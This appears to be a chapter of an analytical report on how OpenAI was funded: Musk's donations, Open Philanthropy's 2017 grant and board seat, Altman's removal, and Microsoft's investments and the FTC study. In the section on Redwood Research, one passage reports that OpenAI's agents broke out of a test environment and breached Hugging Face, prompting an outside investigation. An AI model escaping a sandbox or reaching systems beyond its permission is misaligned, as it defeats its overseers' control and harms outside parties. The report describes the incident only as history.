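Musk never paid most of the billion. He testified that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That is less than 4% of the pledge. In 2023 he had said it was $100 million. PBS News reported that he gave the money between December 2015 and May 2017, although Bloomberg also counted the rent he paid on OpenAI's office until 2020.

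Altman testified that Musk had supplied 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, California Insider reported. If that is right and Musk gave about $38 million, OpenAI received about $136 million in total, and roughly $98 million of it came from others, including the foundation Open Philanthropy. But Musk was more important at the beginning than this percentage suggests, because a donation made in 2019 couldn't pay researchers in 2016.

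Musk testified that he came up with the idea and name for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding, according to The Decoder. But the idea of a new laboratory first appears in Altman's email, and Altman testified that he put in $3.75 million of his own money at the start. Musk's claim about recruitment is stronger. He said he persuaded Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, to join, and that Page never spoke to him again. He also said that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone, though Altman handled the terms of the computing deal that followed.

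### Musk leaves and founds xAI

By July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he expected to need more each year. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted a majority stake and control at the start, which he said would shrink as other investors joined. In September Sutskever and Brockman objected that the arrangement could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

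In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he came to favour attaching it to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board the following month. Altman testified that Musk had cut off donations of $5 million a quarter after failing to get his way, which left OpenAI very short of cash. Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, according to The Mendocino Voice, but they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions.

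Musk stopped funding OpenAI much as Thiel had stopped funding DeepMind, and both young laboratories turned to large technology companies, OpenAI to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google. But Musk's donations would not have been enough for long. Even at $5 million a quarter, he would have needed 50 years to give the full $1 billion. OpenAI would almost certainly have needed a richer backer anyway, but perhaps later and on better terms.

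Musk founded the for-profit company xAI in 2023. At the trial he said that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it out of the control of people who wanted to profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Under questioning he acknowledged that being for-profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. Musk had set out to keep AI away from large corporations, but he has since put xAI inside one through its acquisition by SpaceX.

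The lawsuit did not settle these disputes, so much of the testimony remains one interested party's word against another's. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, but on May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, and the jury found that any harm to him had come before them. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

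### Would the next laboratory have appeared anyway?

The founders' emails show that Google's lead was a reason for starting OpenAI, but not that OpenAI would never have been founded without DeepMind. Altman named Google in his email, and Google was already assembling several AI teams when it approached DeepMind. Google also had far more hardware than DeepMind. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics processors, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from it for AlphaGo, its Go-playing system. If Thiel had never funded DeepMind, Altman would probably still have wanted a competitor to Google. Musk might have been harder to persuade, since DeepMind was the laboratory he worried about most.

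Progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was also attracting companies that had no dispute with Google's owners. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind nearly two years before OpenAI began, and Thiel already considered the field mainstream in 2012. The salaries companies offered in 2016 are weaker evidence of independent interest, because some of the offers were meant to keep people from joining OpenAI.

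That makes more competition likely, but not OpenAI in particular. Facebook and Apple were adding research groups to existing businesses, whereas a new nonprofit had to persuade scientists to turn down much better pay. Musk's name, pledge and personal calls helped it do that. Altman had strong reason in 2026 to minimize Musk's role, but he still called him a "critical contributor" in court, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Without Musk, Altman could probably have opened some kind of laboratory at Y Combinator, but it is much less certain that Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, would have left Google for it.

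Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that Altman and Musk triggered it for reasons of their own. They could both be partly right. If another independent laboratory would have appeared two years later anyway, funding OpenAI added two years of competition. That matters a great deal if those years would otherwise have gone into safety research, but very little if Google would have moved just as fast alone.

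OpenAI helped its competitors in its early years by publishing so much. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that a laboratory that publishes openly but can't compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at greater scale. Donations meant to create a counterweight to Google therefore also paid for research that Google used.

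The case that OpenAI's funding led to xAI is weaker. Musk lost a fight for control of OpenAI and later founded a competitor, as he had after failing to buy DeepMind, but this time five years passed first. By then, ChatGPT had shown that a chatbot could attract enormous numbers of customers, and Musk was rich enough to enter that market whether or not he had funded OpenAI. His history with OpenAI gave him a grievance and some knowledge of the business, and it may have made him enter sooner.

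## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, about two months before Musk stopped donating, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. As a donor it received no shares in OpenAI, but its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board, which gave it a vote. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on the risks of advanced AI and had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

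### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that funding OpenAI's research would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky would visit OpenAI about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to press for more research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems. He also planned to encourage "high-quality basic research", which could just as easily speed up AI development as make AI safer.

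Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It hoped that a relationship with one of them would make safety research more respectable and give people who cared about safety somewhere to work. Open Philanthropy was therefore relying on an endorsement effect itself, expecting a famous laboratory's reputation to help a field that many people still found odd.

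Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for giving OpenAI much more than it had given groups that worked only on AI risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that studied the risks without building AI. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with a leading laboratory to be useful in more possible futures than any single line of research. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but that did not guarantee it any say in what OpenAI did.

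OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Restricting the grant to safety might have changed little, since OpenAI could have moved some of its other money out of safety research. But the restriction would have made it easier to check what Open Philanthropy got for its $30 million.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had consulted its technical advisers about the grant and had relied largely on them in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates. Some of that advice may therefore have come from OpenAI employees. Open Philanthropy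 expected the existing relationships to make communication easier.

### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

OpenAI's nonprofit had expenses of $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about a fifth of its budget. Open Philanthropy gave about 22% of the roughly $136 million that OpenAI seems to have received in donations by 2020, only $8 million less than Musk gave.

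Moskovitz later discussed the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum, after rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI had already been running for more than a year when the grant was made. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. He also thought the first donors might have given more instead. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI at all and hoped it had slowed AI down.

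A grant could slow a laboratory down if it delayed a much larger investment. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, the $30 million grant would last seven months. If it delayed Microsoft's first $1 billion by that long, OpenAI may have made less progress than it would have without the grant. This assumes that Microsoft would have invested as much seven months earlier, when OpenAI had less work to show.

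Another commenter on the forum doubted that OpenAI could have counted on impressing investors in time. The commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a spectacular result. On those numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success. The same amount raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that already has $100 million, and makes almost no difference to one that has $1 billion.

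The value of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI could get. Moskovitz pointed out that its original donors had promised up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on, but Musk left most of his pledge unpaid. The roughly $50 million that Altman and Brockman later raised from charitable donors is better evidence for Moskovitz's point, since it shows that other people were willing to give. OpenAI needed that money to replace Musk's, though, and without Open Philanthropy it would have had to raise another $10 million a year.

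Moskovitz also disagreed that a laboratory needs a spectacular result to raise money. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its existence. Moskovitz wrote that raising money there took some smaller milestones along the way and an investor who was excited about the story. By his account, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million, not a billion, at whatever price it could get. If so, OpenAI might have given up a larger stake in the company without the grant but lost hardly any time.

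Moskovitz remembered Altman offering the board seat as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not", rather than as something OpenAI had to sell. But Moskovitz is describing his own donation, and people raising money often try not to look desperate. The grant probably gave OpenAI some money it wouldn't otherwise have had, but it probably wasn't decisive. It may have sped up or slowed down OpenAI's progress by a few months.

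### Hoffman's objection

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, some people thought the board seat was a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI had been promised. In the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Ben Hoffman (2017) saw the low price as a cause for concern. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's approval of it as an AI safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the approval look even stronger.

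One commenter asked whether OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders, plenty of funding and all the talent it wanted. Another said they had never heard anyone conclude that OpenAI must be serious about safety because Open Philanthropy was involved. Hoffman replied that he was more worried about people who would come to the subject a year later, see that a leading funder of AI safety had chosen OpenAI, and take this as a recommendation. He added that if the other safety groups Open Philanthropy funded said little about OpenAI's faults, newcomers might also take their silence for agreement.

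A third commenter pointed out that the $1 billion had only been pledged, so the grant might be much more than 3% of OpenAI's usable money. The later figures support this. Hoffman answered that this would make the grant worse, because it would substantially enlarge an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous.

His two objections are in tension, because the more OpenAI needed the money, the less reason there is to think it was really after the endorsement. But they could both be partly right, since a donor who covers a fifth of a laboratory's budget can pay for its growth and improve its reputation at the same time.

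There is little direct evidence that the endorsement had the effect Hoffman feared. Critics on the forum later wrote that the relationship had led people to take jobs at OpenAI, but they relied on what they had seen at conferences and on job boards. OpenAI was also famous by then for other reasons. Isolating the effect would require knowing how many safety-minded recruits turned down other work because Open Philanthropy's involvement reassured them.

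### Did safety-minded staff speed up AI?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a 2023 forum discussion that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. (Longtermists put great moral weight on how the distant future turns out.) The speed-up from the $30 million grant seemed tiny to him by comparison.

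The comparison is plausible because skilled work can be worth more than $30 million. If a laboratory paid 20 researchers $500,000 a year each for six years, it would spend $60 million, twice the grant, because it expected their work to be worth more than that. People who join out of concern for safety may still advance AI, either because they end up working on more capable systems or because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product.

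But Greenblatt did not show how he arrived at his estimate of six months to three years, which he said was higher than those of other people he had talked to. The estimate depends largely on who would otherwise have filled the jobs. Another participant was surprised that employing effective altruists instead of other people could make such a difference. OpenAI could offer high salaries and interesting work, so it would probably have filled most of the jobs with other good researchers.

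Greenblatt acknowledged that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, and Amodei and Christiano were already there in 2017. If the grant caused 5% of the staff effect, his range shrinks to 9 to 55 days. The true percentage is unknown, but even a small one could make the grant's effect on recruitment more important than the money.

Despite the speed-up, Greenblatt thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. He believed the board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI and had led to more emphasis on alignment, for a modest price. He also guessed that having safety-minded people on the staff was good overall, because of their safety research and the influence they gained.

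Greenblatt and a critic also tried to quantify the tradeoff. Greenblatt said he would gladly accept a race that was 0.001% faster if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment. Over ten years of development, 0.001% is less than an hour. The critic thought that a speed-up of 0.1%, or just under four days in ten years, would probably do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was unsure enough that a decent counterargument would change their mind. Greenblatt conceded that the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. Neither had a way to measure how focused OpenAI was on alignment, or how much a 5% increase would improve safety.

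### Karnofsky on the board

Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that any one director's effect is hard to establish, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to positive changes but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them, so outsiders can't check this second-hand claim.

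Karnofsky was a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit company and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. This was probably the most important governance decision during his time on the board. His seat had more effect than its cost would suggest if he helped to secure that control, but he may have changed very little if the other directors wanted it anyway.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Holden Karnofsky about the grant in January 2023 (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*). Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He defended the grant on separate grounds, as a way for Open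 Philanthropy to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

The comparison with a less careful company is a better defence of OpenAI than of the grant. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, the grant did not prevent a worse laboratory from taking OpenAI's place. The defence of the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky changed as a director, and he gave Patel no example of such a change.

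Karnofsky left the board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had by then co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Outsiders have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Even if he did, she did not represent Open Philanthropy, and her duty as a director was to OpenAI's mission.

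### The removal of Altman

Toner and her fellow directors had trouble finding out what OpenAI was doing, which made it hard for them to use their votes well. In 2026 she testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the Musk trial for The Verge. She said this hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she also described a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

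On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid and removed Brockman as a director. Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever made up the majority. Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about him. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year, which supports her account. A forum commenter in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* had assumed instead that the other three persuaded Sutskever.

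Altman's removal appears to have started with OpenAI's own chief scientist, whom Musk had recruited. This matters for judging the grant because, if Toner had persuaded the other directors, the removal could be traced at least loosely to Open Philanthropy's seat. Concern about Altman also went beyond the safety-minded directors. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

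Toner's vote was still necessary. The board had six members, so if she or any of the other three had refused, the remaining three would have been one vote short of a majority. A different director in her place might not have agreed, but might equally have shared her views, since safety was part of OpenAI's purpose from the start.

Altman's removal lasted five days. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal website, reports that 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board stepped down and brought him back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire all of them, which made the threat credible. The directors had also failed to explain the removal to the staff, and Emmett Shear, whom they had chosen to run the company after Murati, threatened to resign unless they told him their reasons.

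The day after Altman's dismissal, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that he might return and force out the safety-focused directors. Altman returned on November 22. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, as CBS News noted in its account of the trial, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board. In March 2024, an inquiry concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

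Critics of the grant later cited Altman's return as proof that Open Philanthropy had gained little influence for its money. One defender replied that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying out, and that the critics would have judged the grant very differently if he had. That is a fair objection to judging the decision only by its result, but the directors' weakness was not just bad luck. They could legally dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could make OpenAI nearly worthless without him. The grant had run out years earlier, so Open Philanthropy had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. Moskovitz concluded that it is very hard to remove someone from power without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

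### Influence without a grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since put more money into people who examine developers from outside. In November 2025 it awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a safety group whose chief scientist is Greenblatt, The Next Web reported. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, an evaluation group.

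The Redwood grant was larger than the one to OpenAI, and none of it paid for OpenAI's own research or computing. Redwood can also publish criticism more freely than a director, who has a duty of confidentiality. But Redwood got into the building because OpenAI invited it, and the invitation came after the breach. Greenblatt's position also gives him a stake in the funder's reputation, although he defended the 2017 grant before Redwood received its grant.

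Christiano, one of the two advisers named in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He serves on the committee that oversees safety and security, and he joined to offer expertise, not to represent a donor. To try to prevent the effect that Hoffman had feared, he stated that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

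## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's response

Microsoft has committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, over 400 times what Open Philanthropy gave. It had previously turned OpenAI down. Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant, made public many of the emails in which Microsoft executives argued about the decision. Few investments in AI have such an extensive public record, although Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case and the published copies have large gaps.

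### A request for $300 million of computing

Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud provider. In 2016 it was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 of the court documents. Microsoft then offered $60 million of computing for the same price, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), and OpenAI switched. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about its terms. If Amazon would still have renewed the old deal, Microsoft's $50 million discount replaced one of $40 million, a displacement of 80%.

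OpenAI soon wanted much more computing power. It was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and in June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers. On August 11 the system beat a professional player, and Nadella sent congratulations. Altman replied with a proposal for the next stage, in which teams of five would play each other. PC Gamer quoted his estimate that it would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business), of which OpenAI could pay only part.

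Altman was asking for computing worth about six times what OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2018. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently elsewhere, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. He expected some good publicity from Altman and Musk but refused to "take a complete bath" for it.

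Microsoft declined, but this didn't stop the Dota project. OpenAI went instead to Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had wanted to counter. OpenAI's small budget suggests that it either used far less than $300 million of computing or got a very large discount.

Altman tried again a few months later, proposing a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox games business in which OpenAI would share its technology in return for more computing. The Xbox managers were interested but couldn't cover the cost. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft get ahead, although he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning only a source of graphics processors.

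By January 2018 the executives were also worried about Amazon. One of them reported that OpenAI's staff had been seen near Amazon's headquarters. Scott imagined them leaving for Amazon "in a huff" and criticising Azure. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition", as Sherwood News reported. But Scott doubted that keeping OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price, and fear of Amazon alone didn't persuade Microsoft to pay.

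### Why Microsoft changed its mind

In a June 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, now public as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott wrote that he had dismissed the laboratories while they competed at games. He took them seriously once they used the infrastructure built for those games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google, he became "very, very worried".

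Scott's main example was BERT, a Google language model that helped computers interpret text. Microsoft knew the design but took about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into its products and begin work on larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had risen by ten percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

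Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates preferred to build the technology inside Microsoft. Nadella later testified that he and Scott made the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising approach.

So Microsoft's investment, like the founding of OpenAI, was a response to Google. Microsoft would probably have used the money for something else otherwise. If it had followed Gates's advice, it would have spent some of the money on its own researchers, who by Scott's account would have taken a long time to catch up. Investing in OpenAI moved the money to a faster team, which added something to the field, but less than the full amount would suggest.

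Microsoft also gained from the talent that OpenAI's donors had already paid to gather. When Scott heard in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered whether its big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded such a concentration of talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### Who else could have paid?

| Date | What Microsoft did | OpenAI's other options |
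|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gave a $50 million discount on computing | Amazon's discount of $40 million |
| 2017 | Refused about $300 million of computing | Google, which supplied the Dota project |
| July 2019 | Invested $1 billion, with an option for another | A $500 million funding round, already under way |
| March 2021 | Agreed to invest up to $2 billion | Unclear |
| January 2023 | Agreed to invest $10 billion | Probably few when talks began, and many after ChatGPT |
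| October 2024 | Invested about $750 million | Other investors, who supplied the rest of a $6.6 billion round |
| Early 2026 | Stayed out | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, who offered up to $110 billion |

The best evidence on whether Microsoft's money displaced other investors' money is from 2019. GeekWire reported that, according to Scott's testimony, OpenAI was already raising $500 million while Microsoft was still far from committing. Microsoft ended up contributing 85% of the capital from investors. If that share included its full $1 billion, the other investors had put in about $176 million.

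If the other investors would have filled the whole $500 million round themselves, Microsoft's $1 billion displaced about $324 million of their money, or roughly a third of Microsoft's investment. If they had already given as much as they were willing to, it displaced nothing. Another cloud provider could have replaced more of Microsoft's money. Microsoft's executives clearly thought Amazon might, but their fear isn't evidence that Amazon made an offer.

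The $10 billion deal of January 2023 is harder to judge because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations. Talks began in the summer of 2022, when Altman was telling staff that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure the next investment. OpenAI would have had less reason to accept that target if other backers had been waiting. By the time the deal closed, ChatGPT had about 100 million users, and OpenAI could probably have raised much of the money elsewhere, though perhaps not from an investor that could also supply the computing power.

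By early 2026, Microsoft's money had become replaceable. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reported that Microsoft took no part in the $110 billion funding round. Over ten years, displacement, the extent to which other funders would have supplied the money anyway, seems to have fallen and then risen again. It was lowest when OpenAI's costs had grown too large for donors and venture capital firms to cover but OpenAI had not yet shown that it could attract customers.

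### Exclusivity and control

The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider and gave it a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which Microsoft described in 2020 as one of the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. In exchange, OpenAI became less free to change providers. The FTC noted that changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving its software to Microsoft's Azure cloud 17 months after the deal. This gives some idea of how long leaving would have taken.

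Because OpenAI could get computing capacity only from Microsoft, it depended on how fast Microsoft could build more. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Other providers were short of chips too, so OpenAI might not have found enough capacity even if Microsoft had let it use them.

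Access to OpenAI's models protected Microsoft in case OpenAI collapsed. In November 2023, during the week of Altman's removal, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing and data. This helps explain why his offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had more leverage over the company than Open Philanthropy ever had in its four years with a board vote. Microsoft's 85% share of the capital gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. The directors who dismissed Altman didn't consult Microsoft, and Murati warned Nadella only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. By the following evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his employees, which Nadella estimated would cost about $25 billion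 to set up and staff. Nadella and Scott then discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board with Altman by text message, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one of them.

Microsoft also pressed OpenAI to earn money. OpenAI responded to the $100 million target by hiring more people to sell its products to businesses. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription and told him that sooner was best. OpenAI launched one about two weeks later. Altman already wanted to charge because the service was overloaded, so Nadella's messages may not have changed the launch date.

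### A limit on the investor's own research

Until October 2025, the agreement also restricted Microsoft's own attempts to build AGI. The main evidence for this restriction is the announcement of its removal, which said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't describe the earlier rule. Microsoft still developed its own AI, including a family of small models called Phi.

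A limit of this kind protects a developer from an investor that knows its methods. In terms of Loury's model, it also means that the investment removes one firm from the race while speeding up another. Here the funding probably mattered more than the limit, because Microsoft was years behind and OpenAI was near the front.

OpenAI had another protection, a clause that would end Microsoft's access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep the most powerful systems out of investors' hands, but the clause also gave the company bargaining power, regardless of how advanced its technology was.

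### The terms loosen

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company. Funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on finishing this by the end of the year, but Microsoft could block the change with rights it had bought in 2019. Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion.

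| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI buys computing | Azure only, later with a right of first refusal for Microsoft | Anywhere, but with $250 billion more promised to Azure | Anywhere, with Azure as primary partner |
| Where developers can buy access to its models | Azure or OpenAI itself | Mostly unchanged until AGI | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Ends for new models if OpenAI declares AGI | Lasts to 2032, even after AGI | Lasts to 2032, but no longer exclusive |
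| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |

An independent panel now had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before such a declaration, its models still had to stay below a computing limit, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems behind leading models at the time.

Six days after the October deal, OpenAI used its freedom to buy computing elsewhere by signing a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In 2026, Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit over another agreement between OpenAI and Amazon, worth $50 billion, because it thought the agreement violated its exclusive rights.

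The companies instead settled on new terms, under which OpenAI gained the right on April 27 to sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, which Quartz (2026) put at 20%, but the total is now capped. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* put the cap at $38 billion and OpenAI's estimated saving at $97 billion. If that estimate is roughly right, the new terms may have saved OpenAI more money than Microsoft has invested in it.

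Microsoft became more of a competitor. At its 2026 developer conference, it presented seven models of its own, including MAI-Thinking-1, which it said it had trained from scratch without using the output of OpenAI's models. HotHardware linked this to the April agreement. The October agreement is a more likely cause, because it had already lifted the restriction and a new model takes months to prepare. Microsoft had also been building up its staff since March 2024, when it hired DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to run its consumer AI business. The restriction therefore seems only to have delayed competition from Microsoft.

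Microsoft can easily afford to compete. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of its total. Microsoft promised the same amount in its largest investment in OpenAI, though the $10 billion is revenue, not profit, and serving OpenAI is expensive. Hood had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits.

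### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It also asked about each investor's influence over its partner and any analysis of the effect on competition. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its staff read what the five companies sent, along with public reports, but didn't collect evidence from their competitors or customers.

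The study found that providers received much more than shares. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud. One provider saw its partner's weekly revenue. One document described engineers who worked inside the partner company as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

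Providers also took less financial risk than the size of their investments suggests. One provider wrote that it could rent the computing equipment to other customers or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. Much of the equipment's effect on the supply of computing would therefore remain.

The documents gave conflicting evidence on whether an investment adds a competitor. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models were good enough to compete. In another document, a provider's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for their own generative AI as well as a partner's. The first kind of provider will eventually enter the race with what it has learned, while the second leaves the race to its partner. The FTC did not name either provider, but Microsoft has behaved in both ways at different times.

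In a separate section on possible harms, the staff wrote that the partnerships might leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it costly to change providers, and give providers an unfair information advantage. One provider wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. Another document mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

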